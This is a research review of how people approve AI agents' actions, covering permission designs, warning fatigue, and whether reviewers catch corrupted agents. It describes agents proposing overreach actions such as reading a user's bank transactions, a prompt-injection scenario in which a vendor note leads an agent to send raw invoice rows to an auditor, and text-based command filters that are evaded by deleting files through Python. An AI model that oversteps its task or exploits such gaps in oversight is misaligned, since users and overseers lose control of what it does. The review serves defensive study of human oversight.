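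The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were needed for the day's goals, such as booking a $35 ride. The other seven were overreach actions, such as buying a lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions to help with a budget. No attacker was involved. Each request described the action in plain words and named the data, recipient or amount, so participants could check it against the task by reading one line.

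Yan compared three permission designs. Thirty-four people answered a permission request for every action. Another 44 answered requests for only ten actions, because a model had reviewed the actions in advance and let the other eight run. The remaining 35 first set a standing rule for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Each rule could allow such actions, forbid them or tell the assistant to ask. Five harmless actions fell outside the categories and ran automatically.

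People who answered every request approved 40.3 per cent of the overreach actions, less than half the unsafe approval rate of Anthropic's testers, while 94.1 per cent of the required actions went ahead. This gap of more than 50 points is difficult to explain unless many of them were comparing the requests with the task. They spent an average of nearly eight seconds on each request, which is long enough to read a line and think about it. These results are the strongest experimental support so far for the view that people can judge a specific proposal.

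The share of people who approved each overreach request varied widely:

| Overreach action | Asked every time | Model reviewed first | Set own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
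| Post publicly about the trip | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |
| All seven | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The call to the airport raises the averages. Without it, people who answered every request approved 32.4 per cent. Many travellers would be glad of such a call, which shows a difficulty in scoring the experiment. Yan counts an action as overreach if the assigned task did not require it, whether or not the participant would have liked it. The participants were running somebody else's errands, with none of their own money or messages at stake, so some may have approved an action because they considered it and saw no reason to refuse, rather than by mistake.

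In the first column, exactly 12 of the 34 people approved each of four very different actions: the insurance, the deletion, the bank transactions and the private messages. The totals are not enough to tell whether these were the same 12 people. If they were, about a third of the group approved almost anything while the rest judged rather well, and the average is not an accurate description of either group.

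The reviewing model's record counts against the claim that only the user can judge a proposed action. The model was given the task, the preceding scene and the proposed action, but nothing about the participant, and it referred all seven overreach actions to a person, along with only three required ones. People then approved the overreach actions 46.1 per cent of the time. They answered ten requests instead of 18, and there is no sign that the lighter load made them stricter. However, Yan had defined overreach as a departure from the written task, which a model that can read the task is well placed to detect. A harder test would use actions that are wrong for reasons only the user knows, such as accepting a dinner invitation from someone with whom the user has quarrelled.

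### Asking to be asked

The results for people who set their own rules raise a more serious objection. These people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and 16 of the 35 chose it for all four categories. They approved 66.8 per cent of the overreach requests they saw, and their approval rate was the highest of the three groups for each of the seven actions. Of the 245 overreach actions the assistant proposed to them, 148 went ahead, 133 because a person approved them and 15 because an "allow" rule let them through. If users' knowledge of their own wishes were enough, this group should have been the best judges in the study, because they had thought about what an assistant might do and reserved the decision for themselves.

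Comparing this group with the others takes care because its members saw only the actions that their own rules referred to them. Anyone who had forbidden a category never faced a request about it, so the answers may come disproportionately from more permissive people. That cannot be the whole explanation, because if actions blocked by a "never" rule count as refusals and actions let through by an "allow" rule count as approvals, 60.4 per cent of actions still went ahead, against 40.3 per cent for people who answered every request.

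Yan also added participants to the rule-setting group late, when new participants were no longer randomly assigned among the three groups. Among the 94 people from the original random assignment, the rule-setters blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who answered everything, compared with 20 points in the full sample. So the late additions did not create the gap, though only 16 of the 94 were rule-setters. The difference between the rule-setters and the group with the reviewing model was smaller and was not statistically significant after Yan's correction for multiple comparisons.

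The experiment cannot show why the rule-setters approved more. The designs differed in several ways, including when people decided and how many requests they saw, and the comparison of approval rates was exploratory. Haste does not seem to be the reason, because the rule-setters spent about nine seconds on each request. That was a little more than the people who answered all 18, although those 18 included some trivial ones such as searching the inbox. Choosing "ask" may feel like taking a precaution, so that when the request arrives the user thinks she has already been careful. This is a guess, but it would fit the finding that participants in all three groups reported feeling in control.

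An "ask" rule postpones the decision, though it looks like the cautious middle option. The rules for private information are the clearest example. Every private-data action in the simulated day was overreach, so "never" would have blocked them all without hindering the task. Ten of the 35 people chose "never", and 23 chose "ask". They could not have known which actions the agent would propose, and wanting to see each case is reasonable for someone who intends to examine it carefully. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 22.4 per cent of respondents likewise refused blanket permission because they preferred to be asked each time.

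Yan's proposed remedy is to help people adopt narrower rules. For instance, after a user approves several messages to one recipient, the assistant could offer to allow messages to that recipient and keep asking about new ones. Salerno and colleagues caution that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness or a deadline rather than a preference. A rule inferred from them could make careless answers permanent. Yan would have the user confirm the new rule, but that adds another approval request.

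Some rule-setters also changed their minds. Before the day began, all participants said how they would want an assistant to handle eight examples, such as buying an optional extra they had not asked for. The rule-setters later approved 24 of the 56 requests they received for overreach actions that matched an example they had answered with "never". Seventeen of the 35 did this at least once. Some may have had good reasons, since $12 of insurance for a particular flight is not the same as an optional extra in the abstract. But the argument from intent assumes that the user already knows what she wants when she reads the request. If she partly decides while reading, then the information in the request, and who wrote it, can affect what she decides she wants.

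## The case that approving an agent is harder than heeding a warning

The argument from intent treats the user's involvement in the task as an advantage because she knows what she asked for, but that involvement may also be why she doesn't look for trouble. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) argues that a person who delegates work to an agent stops asking "Is this safe?" and starts asking "Is this done?" If this is right, an approval request is at a disadvantage compared with a browser warning because it reaches someone who is waiting for a result and expects one.

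### From suspicion to delegation

A certificate warning concerns a stranger's website, and most people know that some strangers online are dishonest. They have also learned a few signs of fraud, such as an unfamiliar sender or a demand for a password. An approval request comes from a program the user chose, concerns a job she gave it, and mentions files and people she recognises. If an attacker has misled the agent, the result looks like ordinary work from her own assistant, without the signs she knows. Li and colleagues call this agent-mediated deception, but a mistake the agent made without an attacker's involvement would look the same to her.

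Some users describe this change in themselves. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026). One said that you know what the final result should be and do not care what commands the AI gives "as long as the end goal is achieved". Another said they did not look at much of what an agent was doing "unless it is not working".

Other people intend to keep more control. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) reports 392 trials in which participants rated their trust in an AI system and chose whether to delegate fully, verify its work or do without it. They chose to verify or do without in 79.3 per cent of the trials where trust was high, which suggests that trust does not simply replace suspicion. But checking well is harder than deciding to check. In the study by Li and colleagues,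 75.9 per cent of participants said beforehand that they often double-checked AI output, but few of them noticed much.

### Nine tasks with a corrupted agent

Li and colleagues recruited 303 people through Prolific, an online research panel, and gave each three of nine tasks to do with an agent's help. The tasks included writing cover letters, choosing the best job candidate, preparing a medical report, answering email and comparing ways to travel. The researchers had corrupted the agent in all nine tasks so that its work was biased or wrong, or gave away private information. Participants did not know that the study was about security. They later answered a questionnaire about whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable and, if so, what.

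Each participant worked under one of three kinds of warning. The mildest was a single notice at the start. A stronger one put an icon and a short caution beside each of the agent's responses. The strongest halted the work when the output was suspicious, and participants had to acknowledge the alert before continuing.

| Warning | Everyone noticed | Technical experts noticed | Others noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
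| Notice at the start | 8.6% | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| Reminder beside every response | 20.0% | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| Alert that halts the work | 25.0% | 22.2% | 26.5% |

Fewer still correctly identified what was wrong, 2.7 per cent with the notice and 17.2 per cent with the alert. Only 24 per cent of participants saw the notice, so the first row is probably close to what people catch with no warning.

The paper's text gives group sizes of 101, 103 and 99 people, but its tables give 183, 60 and 60. The percentages fit the tables. With three tasks each, 60 people make 180 cases, and 36 and 45 of those are exactly 20.0 and 25.0 per cent. Groups of 103 and 99 cannot produce those percentages. So the rates are probably shares of tasks, not of people, and those for the two stronger warnings are probably based on far fewer participants than the text reports.

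The scoring was also generous, because an answer of "Unsure" counted as noticing. Li and colleagues report no trials with an uncorrupted agent, so we can't tell how often people would have objected to sound work. The alert appeared only when the output was suspicious, so some participants may have reported something unusual just because they saw an alert. These problems are less likely to explain the rise in correct identification. When people noticed something, they could say what was wrong less than a third of the time with the notice and more than two-thirds of the time with the alert.

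Li and colleagues also claim that people knew which tasks were risky but did not act on that knowledge. Participants rated the problem in the medical task the most severe, at 4.33 out of 5, yet noticed it only 7.3 per cent of the time. But in the published example of the severity question, the participant reads about the manipulation before rating it, so people may have been rating a risk that had not occurred to them during the task.

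The agents in this study ran on GPT-4o, a model several generations old. Newer models are harder to corrupt, but that affects how often people encounter a corrupted agent more than what they notice when they do. A more important limitation is that participants judged the agent's output instead of answering approval requests. A request would have forced a decision, which might have helped, but it could also have shown them less, because approval requests describe actions and much of what went wrong in this study was in the content. For example, "Send the report to the patient?" matches what the doctor asked for even if the diagnosis in the report is wrong.

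### Doing the task and watching it done

Li and colleagues cannot show that delegation caused the low rates, because nobody in their study did the same tasks without an agent. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, using websites with dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate visitors into choices they might not otherwise make. Twenty-two people did eight tasks themselves and supervised eight more by watching recordings of Operator, OpenAI's browser agent. Letting the video play counted as approval, and skipping ahead as disagreement.

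As the delegation argument predicts, people noticed less when they supervised an agent. They reported seeing no manipulation 66 per cent of the time, against 59 per cent when they worked alone. Several had looked only at the item the agent picked, and one said "I did not even see other ones". Yet supervisors avoided ten of the 16 manipulative designs more often than people working alone, four equally often and two less often. (The paper's text counts 14 improvements, apparently by including the ties.) For settings that a website had selected in advance, avoidance rose from 33.3 to 80.0 per cent.

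Tang and colleagues attribute the improvement to caution. Participants often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions, and so avoided manipulations they had never identified. Study participants lose nothing by abandoning a purchase, though, while people who need the item do. Operator may also account for some of the improvement, since the researchers chose it because it had avoided more dark patterns than the other five agents they tested. Even so, the result weakens the pessimists' case, because people supervising an agent can notice less and still come to less harm if they stop whenever something looks odd.

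### What expertise is worth

Technical experts in the study by Li and colleagues did no better than other participants at noticing problems. They noticed slightly less under every warning, which the researchers call the "Expert's Paradox". The researchers suggest that experts judge the quality of the agent's work but trust how the agent produced it. However, chance could easily produce a gap this small. At three tasks per person, experts noticed something in 44 of 357 cases (12.3 per cent) and the others in 84 of 552 (15.2 per cent). The experts may also have faced problems that were harder to spot, because the researchers assigned the medical task and both coding tasks to people with relevant backgrounds.

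Expertise did seem to help in an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, in which 36 people used a coding agent to write short Python functions. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code passed the supplied checks but contained a defect. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects. Beginners found and fixed 16.7 per cent, intermediate programmers 39.1 per cent and advanced programmers 57.1 per cent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with agents made no difference.

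Although the instructions stated that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed or failed to fix the defect. In 65 of the 71 cases they did something beyond the compulsory check, but in 23 of those 65 they only did something general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. One participant explained that when the tests and the checks had passed, "I assumed the solution was correct". This participant treated a sign that the work was finished as evidence that it was correct, which is the substitution that Li and colleagues describe.

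A visible failure made people suspicious again, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a single correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, so the difference may not be reliable. Past failures may not have much lasting effect on caution either. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which had people rate 23 kinds of agent failure, found that those who had experienced a failure thought it less serious and were less reluctant to delegate. But participants in the study by Li and colleagues who reported no earlier problems with AI noticed less than the rest, 5.0 per cent against 9.5.

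### Warnings that reassure

Li and colleagues found that people who missed the problem often said afterwards that they trusted AI systems more, especially if they had seen the reminder or the alert. One IT professional said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". Among people who saw the alert, those who missed the problem also found the experience more pleasant than those who noticed it (4.59 against 3.96 out of 5). Those who missed it seem to have taken the warnings as evidence that the system was carefully built. An agent that keeps asking permission could give the same impression, and Yan's participants reported feeling in control while approving a good deal of overreach.

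But the study had no group without warnings, and anyone who gets through three tasks without noticing a fault has some reason to trust the agent more. In a larger experiment, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some saw a banner saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. That banner lowered trust instead, though only by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. A banner saying only that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. So a warning can raise or lower trust, probably depending on whether it names a specific fault.

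Lower trust did not protect people, though. Those who saw the explicit banner were still about as sure they were in the right, and no more willing to reconcile. Ibrahim and colleagues worry that such labels give "a false sense of protection". For approvals, this is more troubling than the effect on trust, because a user could trust her agent less and still approve the same actions.

Better displays can also make people more confident in wrong judgements. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, asked 12 employees of a technology firm to judge whether an agent's answers were correct, using either its ordinary log or a new interface that listed the task's requirements and marked which ones the agent had met. These marks were based on the agent's own reasoning, including its mistakes. Accuracy was 72.9 per cent with the log and 77.1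 per cent with the new interface, a negligible difference in a study this small. But when people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 3.6 out of 7 with the log and 4.8 with the new interface.

### Where checking was easy

Still, interrupting people with an alert nearly tripled how often they noticed something, compared with showing them a notice. The rate rose from 6.3 to 40 per cent in the cover-letter task and from 9.8 to 50 per cent in a web-search task, but only from 7.9 to 15 per cent in the travel task and from 9.3 to 15 per cent in the email task. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of checking. Reading a letter is enough to spot something odd in it, whereas an itinerary or an email needs a detailed check.

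If the 60 people with the alert were spread evenly over the tasks, 20 did each one, and these percentages represent eight, ten, three and three people. The numbers are small, but the contrast cannot come from more careful people having had the easier checks, because the same participants did the cover-letter and travel tasks, and another set did both the search and email tasks. It could come from some problems being more obvious than others, since the researchers did not separately measure how much effort verification took.

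People missed three in four problems even when an alert stopped them at the right moment. Approval requests also stop people, but most concern harmless actions, so people can't take an interruption as a sign that anything is wrong. One would therefore expect them to catch less than 25 per cent of problems this way, as Anthropic's testers did. Yet the people in Yan's experiment who answered every request refused most overreach actions, which they could check by reading one line. The studies differ too much for a strict comparison, but the effort of checking would explain the pattern better than a general loss of suspicion, because all these people had delegated the work.

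That favours those who want better requests, at least for actions a user can check quickly. When checking took a lot of work, even a well-timed alert added only about six or seven percentage points. A clearer request to approve a travel booking will not help much if the user still has to look up every fare herself. The software would have to show her the competing fares, from a source other than the agent.

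## Does specific content keep people reading?

People who expect approval requests to work better than warnings do so largely because each request names a specific file, recipient or command. This reasoning combines two claims. Specific content may lead to a better decision when someone reads it, and it may also keep people reading after dozens of similar requests. The evidence for the first claim is fairly good, but it comes from people who answered only a dozen requests each. Most of the evidence about what happens at the fortieth request comes from older research on dialog boxes, and it is less encouraging.

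### A file for the auditor

Suppose a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. A vendor's note contains planted instructions that lead the agent to fill a file named report.csv with raw invoice rows. The agent then requests approval to email that file to the auditor. The user has allowed it to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. She will find nothing wrong with the request, however carefully she reads it, because the problem arose in an earlier step.

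Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) used scenarios like this one in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* to test how much evidence people need. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. The plainest showed a short description of the action. Another added the exact arguments of the tool call, such as the file and the recipient. The log interface also included the user's original instructions and everything the agent had done so far, in chronological order.

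The organised interface contained the same facts as the log. It showed the user's restriction word for word, the exact action, and, just above the buttons, the combined effect: the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor. Participants could open the events behind that description, but they had to decide for themselves whether the effect broke the restriction. After two practice trials, everyone answered 12 requests, six harmless and six harmful, for a total of 960 decisions.

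| Interface | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension | Median time | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Instructions and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Organised evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

People approved unsafe actions less than half as often when they saw the organised evidence as when they saw the short description. They also took twice as long, found the work considerably harder, and turned down 17 of 120 harmless requests instead of 10. That trade-off is good when half the requests are harmful, but it gets worse as harmful requests become rarer.

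Most of the improvement came from supplying the evidence. Unsafe approvals fell from 39 to 29 out of 120 when the evidence was also organised, an estimated reduction of 7.9 percentage points after adjustment for task type and length. The 95 per cent interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so organising the evidence may have made no difference to approvals. It probably saved people about five seconds per decision. When the violation depended on a multi-step chain, people approved seven of 30 harmful requests with either interface, and the researchers suspect that a single statement compresses such a chain too much.

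Some of the harmful requests may have been easier to spot than real ones. People who saw only the short description refused 54 of the 120 harmful requests. If they received the same mix as the other groups, only 40 of the 120 were recognisable from the action itself, so people refused at least 14 that were not. The scenarios may have contained other hints, or some people may have been suspicious.

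Participants had reason to pay attention, since on average half the requests were harmful. Hossain and colleagues recorded the order of the requests and adjusted for it, but they do not report whether people became more lenient between the first and the twelfth. They expect habituation to become the main danger once violations are rare. The time needed is also a problem. At the median speeds in the experiment, answering 40 requests in an afternoon would take about 11 minutes with the short description and 22 with the organised evidence, and people would have to be willing to do this every afternoon.

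Software can also check the evidence and block actions, so nobody has to keep reading to stop the violations it can detect. In separate tests without participants, the monitor that supplies the organised interface detected 107 of 120 harmful actions. When the researchers let it block anything it flagged or could not assess, one agent's unauthorised actions fell from 52 to 6 in 120 attacks, and another's from 58 to 7. Each agent also completed four fewer of 120 legitimate tasks.

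### A reasonable-looking process

More detail can also make review harder. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 people, using Magentic-UI, a research agent that browses the web. In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once and reviewed a running log with screenshots. They complained that the log was long and repetitive, and they missed small errors that changed the result.

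One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, which only three participants noticed. Another participant, ordering a pizza, read in the log that the agent had put three items in the cart and believed it, though the cart in the browser held two. In both tasks the evidence was available among a great deal of other text.

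With shorter accounts, people missed different errors. For their next study, the researchers summarised finished runs as a flowchart of the agent's steps, a paragraph linked to screenshots, or a checklist of what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People caught 9 of 23 wrong answers with the flowchart, 12 with the paragraph and 15 with the checklist. Each summary came with different tasks, so the ranking is uncertain, but people's explanations of their mistakes are more informative. Those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show that the agent visited the right site and searched for the right thing, but may not show that it then misread the price.

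The last study tested the interface with a mark for each requirement, which raised people's confidence in wrong answers but barely improved their accuracy. They judged two more answers correctly out of 48 than people using the ordinary log. The published averages imply that both groups accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers, and that the gain came from accepting two more correct ones. People who found an error did so sooner with the new interface, after an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. An approval display with the same results would leave the rate of unsafe approvals unchanged and make people more confident in them.

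In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, by contrast, people's confidence matched their accuracy better with the organised evidence than with the log. This is probably because every statement of the combined effect was correct, whereas the marks in the other interface repeated the agent's mistakes. Hossain and colleagues want the next study to use deliberately wrong summaries, to test whether people would open the events behind them and notice the errors.

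The tasks also differed. Judging whether an aquarium price is right requires checking a finished piece of research, but judging whether raw invoice rows may go to an auditor only requires comparing one statement with one restriction. Specific content seems to help most when it reduces the decision to such a comparison.

### The line that changed every time

None of these people answered enough requests to grow used to them. The closest test of repetition is more than a decade old and did not involve agents. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, paid 872 online workers to answer a dialog box as many times as they could in five minutes. One line of the box gave a running count of the boxes dismissed so far, so it changed every time. The count did not affect the answer, since only the Yes button worked. After two and a half minutes, the line changed for most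 groups to an instruction to press No, which would end the task early.

With an ordinary box, 14 per cent of people pressed No the first time the instruction appeared, and 61 per cent never did. New text in every box did not keep them reading, because they had learned that it did not matter.

A series of approval requests resembles this box in some ways. The frame stays the same, one part of the text changes, and the answer is nearly always yes. Unlike the running count, the file name in a request is relevant to the answer. But it seldom changes the decision of a user who accepts nearly every prompt, as Claude Code's users do on average. She can learn to skip the name for much the same reason the workers learned to skip the count.

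Highlighting the line in yellow on black hardly helped, with 15 per cent of people pressing No at once. Designs that held people back did help. Some delayed the Yes button while an animation drew attention to the line, one made people drag the pointer across the line, and one made them retype it. With these designs, between 43 and 73 per cent pressed No at the first opportunity.

Retyping worked best, but more than a quarter of the people who had to retype still did not press No at once. To continue, they must have typed an instruction to press No and then pressed Yes. They may have copied the words without understanding them, or they may not have wanted to stop. One participant reported continuing because the task was fun. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues also note that people annoyed by the delays had more reason to try No, which would exaggerate the benefit.

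Nearly everyone in that experiment had seen many boxes, so it could not show how far attention had fallen. *Harder to Ignore?*, a 2014 follow-up by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, added groups who saw the box only a few times before the change. When the box had no special design, more repetition cut the share of people who responded to the change to about a third. The share did not fall with the two designs that made people interact with the line itself.

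*Replication* (Busse, Fahl and colleagues, 2019) repeated part of this work and confirmed the effect of repetition. The project, which had 1,236 participants overall, also tested a version with money at stake. Each correct click earned a small bonus, and a careless one wiped out everything earned so far. People made fewer careless choices when they could lose money, and the larger bonus had more effect than the smaller one. Approval requests may therefore hold attention better than a meaningless count, because their content has consequences. But a person's first loss changed their behaviour only slightly and briefly, so one bad approval may not make a user careful for long.

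Making people interact with a request slows them down. The median worker took 37 seconds to work out the dragging design the first time and under five seconds with practice, still three or four seconds longer than an ordinary click. Over 40 requests, that adds two or three minutes. Retyping is slower, and Busse and colleagues note that people did not get faster at it. Retyping may suit approving the deletion of a production database, but hardly anyone would tolerate it for each command in a coding session.

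### When a new request looks like an old one

Repetition can also affect how people respond to messages they have not seen before. Vance and colleagues asked 600 online workers to sort pictures of Batman into cartoons and photographs. After each picture, a small notice showed the worker's score, and the worker had to click a button to continue. Each worker saw one browser message with security implications, which replaced the notice after either the first picture or the fifteenth.

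One message, a request to share the user's location, looked very similar to the score notice. The odds that people would allow it were 2.6 times as high after 14 score notices as at the start, which in the published model means a rise in probability from about 25 to 46 per cent. A request to install a browser extension also looked similar, and its rise was from about 25 to 39 per cent, though the evidence was weaker. Two messages about opening or saving files looked quite different from the notice, and people did not accept them more often after the notices.

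The researchers checked whether people were just tired by showing some of them a picture of a yellow duck instead. People responded to the duck no faster after 14 notices than at the start, so tiredness does not explain the result. Habituation to the score notice had apparently spread to messages that resembled it.

Similar and dissimilar messages differ less clearly in their results than the paper suggests. People also responded faster to the warning about saving a file when it came late, but the paper treats this as no change despite a p-value of 0.021. The messages differed in their requests as well as their appearance. Vance and colleagues also acknowledge that people may have become absorbed in the task or learned where to click.

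Their later work supports the main finding. In a 2025 paper, Vance and colleagues report two field experiments and a brain-imaging study in which habituation spread between messages that looked or worked alike. They argue that this can happen even when people can consciously tell the messages apart, and that making the messages look different or require a different response reduces it. An earlier week-long study by members of the same group also found that small changes to a warning's appearance helped. People paid attention to the altered warnings and heeded them 20 per cent more of the time, according to BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018).

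Two requests from the same agent resemble each other far more than a score notice resembles a request for someone's location. Suppose a user has approved a dozen emails to Dana Ortiz, each with a different budget attached. The next box has the same layout, buttons and recipient, but the attachment is named payroll-2027.xlsx. The software treats this as a new request because one argument has changed. But if the user is responding to the general look of the box, she sees a thirteenth copy of a message she has already answered, and the file name that should stop her is only a small part of it.

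None of these experiments used approval requests from an agent, so this is an inference from research on other messages. But it fits what happened with Anthropic's testers, who blocked fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts even though every prompt displayed its own command.

People can also miss a single changed detail even when an experiment does not repeat the prompt. In another part of the 2013 research, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues asked workers to review online games, one of which seemed to need extra software. A box that looked like a Windows message named the publisher as either Microsoft or "Miicr0s0ft". With the ordinary box, 63 per cent installed the software when the publisher was Microsoft and 61 per cent when it was "Miicr0s0ft". In a similar test, a game requested permission either to store a website cookie or to access every file on the computer. Fifty-seven per cent allowed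 the cookie and 51 per cent the file access.

Each box stated exactly what the user was accepting, but changing that detail hardly affected what people did. Well over half of those who saw the suspicious version of the ordinary box could not identify the publisher or the permission afterwards. They may have learned to ignore such boxes over years of using computers. If so, an agent's user may have stopped reading this kind of message before the agent makes its first request.

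Some of the others read the detail and went ahead anyway. Of the 96 people who had to retype the fake publisher's name, 31 still installed the software, and 23 of those 31 could identify the name afterwards. In pilot tests, people who had noticed the misspelling often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software. People can therefore read a request and still not see the danger in it.

This suggests that consequential requests should look different and be answered differently. For example, a user might have to select the recipient's name before an agent can send a file outside the company, while routine requests keep the ordinary buttons. The special design would have to stay rare, because if an agent used it for every command, the requests would look alike again and the delays would give people another reason to turn them off.

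### A script whose contents are not shown

Even a user who reads every word of a request needs to be able to tell from it what will happen. A request is specific if it identifies the exact action, and intelligible if the user can work out what that action will do. Designers can easily make a request specific but not intelligible by printing the command.

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports about coding agents that corrupted, deleted or leaked files, or could have done so. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026, and most come from GitHub. Of these, 158 described actual harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and the rest described a weakness. Among the harmful cases and demonstrated attacks with a known outcome, 40 per cent involved a loss that the user could not recover from.

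The researchers traced 105 reports partly to the user's review of the agent's actions. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the agent asked, but its request showed a command and not the command's effect. A few reports belong to both groups. The reports show that a user can approve exactly what was on the screen and still lose her files. Because people chose to publicise these cases, they can't be used to estimate how often unintelligible requests lead to harm.

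Some of the commands were too complicated to follow. In one example, a user asked Codex to replace the word "hello" in a file. The approval request for this one-word change displayed a line of shell code that checked whether the file existed, printed an error if it did not, made the replacement, and searched for the result. The user could also tell Codex not to ask again about the editing command, so someone who gave up on reading the code might have waived later requests as well.

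A short command can be harder still. Suppose a user asks an agent to get an unfamiliar project running, and a box appears with the command `python3 setup.py`. The box shows the full, exact command, which uses Python to run the instructions in setup.py. But the user still doesn't know what will happen, because that depends on what is in the file. The same command could copy some files into place, delete a folder, or find the key that lets her log in to other computers and send it to a stranger.

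Studying this box for a minute therefore gives a user no better grounds for her answer than glancing at it for a second. She may know something about the project already, such as who wrote it and whether a colleague has run it safely. Otherwise she has to open the script, and perhaps the other files it loads, which could take longer than the job she delegated. The project may not run if she denies the request, so approving it may be reasonable if such scripts are nearly always harmless.

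Reading the script may not be enough either. In another of the paper's examples, an agent runs `cargo build`, an ordinary command for building a program, on a project that relies on a malicious component written by someone else. During the build, the component reads the user's login key and alters her settings. She couldn't tell this from the command, and might not be able to tell from the project's own files.

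Filters that check only a command's text have the same problem. Zhong and colleagues found 52 reports of such filters failing to account for what a command does. For example, an agent barred from using the standard delete command can still delete a file through Python. Neither closer attention by a person nor stricter matching by a filter would solve this problem.

They propose letting the command run and showing its effects afterwards. Their filesystem, YoloFS, holds back an agent's changes to files until the user accepts them. She reviews a list of the files that the agent created, altered or deleted. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS asks her permission before the agent reads the file that contains her key. That question is as specific as the original command, and it is about something she can judge.

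In 11 tests with hidden harmful side effects, agents using YoloFS noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the changes in the other three were held for the user to review. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS needed fewer responses from the user than the ordinary setup, with the same success rate. The tests measured what agents caught and how often the software asked for a response, not whether people would spot one harmful change in a long list. Some participants missed the aquarium's youth price, which suggests that some people would miss such a change.

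A filesystem can't undo an email or a payment after it is sent, so the effect has to be clear from the approval request. This is easier to achieve than for a script, because the recipient and the amount describe most of what will happen. The requests in Yan's experiment gave such details in plain words, and people who answered every request refused most of the overreach.

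## Does a request in the middle of a task get better or worse judgement?

The people who judged requests fairly well in Yan's experiment had no task other than answering the assistant. At work, people usually delegate one task so they can do another, and the agent's request reaches them while they are working on the second.

Suppose a manager has an agent working on next month's staff rota while she writes a speech. While she is in the middle of a sentence, the agent asks permission to cancel Thursday's training session. She is well placed to answer, because she set the task 20 minutes ago and knows who needs the training, but her mind is on the speech. If she refuses, the agent may stop, and she will have to go back and fix the rota herself. If she clicks Allow, she can finish her sentence while the agent carries on. Li and colleagues suggest that when people delegate a task, they stop looking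 for danger and focus on getting the job finished. If so, she has little reason to refuse.

An approval request always comes in the middle of the agent's task, but not always in the middle of the user's. If the manager had been watching the agent work on the rota, she would have had the same knowledge and nothing to distract her. If she had gone to lunch, she would have come back to a question about work she no longer had in mind.

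### Two tasks at once

Dual-task interference is the loss of performance that occurs when someone attempts two tasks at about the same time, even if both are easy. Psychologists have two main explanations. One is that the tasks share a limited mental capacity, so each gets less of it. The other is that some mental operations can serve only one task at a time, so the other task is delayed or done less well. Most earlier research measured how much an interruption harms the task being interrupted. *More Harm Than Good?* (Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues, 2016) measured how much worse people respond to the interruption itself, using security messages as the interruptions.

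In the first experiment, 24 people lay in a brain scanner and answered permission warnings like those Chrome shows before it installs an extension. Beforehand, they learned which permissions were malicious and had to pass a quiz without a mistake. Each person answered 18 warnings while holding a seven-digit code in memory, 18 just after picking the code from a list, and 18 with no code to remember. They had about seven seconds for each warning.

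People went against the training on 22.9 per cent of warnings while holding the code in memory, 8.8 per cent just after finishing with it, and 7.4 per cent when there was no code. The last two rates were statistically indistinguishable, so waiting a few seconds removed nearly all the extra errors. When a warning interrupted the memory task, activity also fell in the medial temporal lobe, a part of the brain involved in recalling facts. The size of this drop accounted for about a quarter of the variation in how much worse people did. They had learned the right answers but apparently had trouble recalling them.

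The second experiment was more realistic. Jenkins and colleagues paid 856 online workers to watch a 30-second advertisement, summarise it on another website, wait while the site processed the video, and copy a code to a payment page. Each worker saw an exact copy of a Chrome message offering to remove unwanted software, at a point in the task that varied from worker to worker.

| When the message appeared | Share who ignored it |
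|---|---|
| Waiting for a page to load | 22.1% |
| Waiting for the site to process the video | 24.5% |
| Just after the video | 43.8% |
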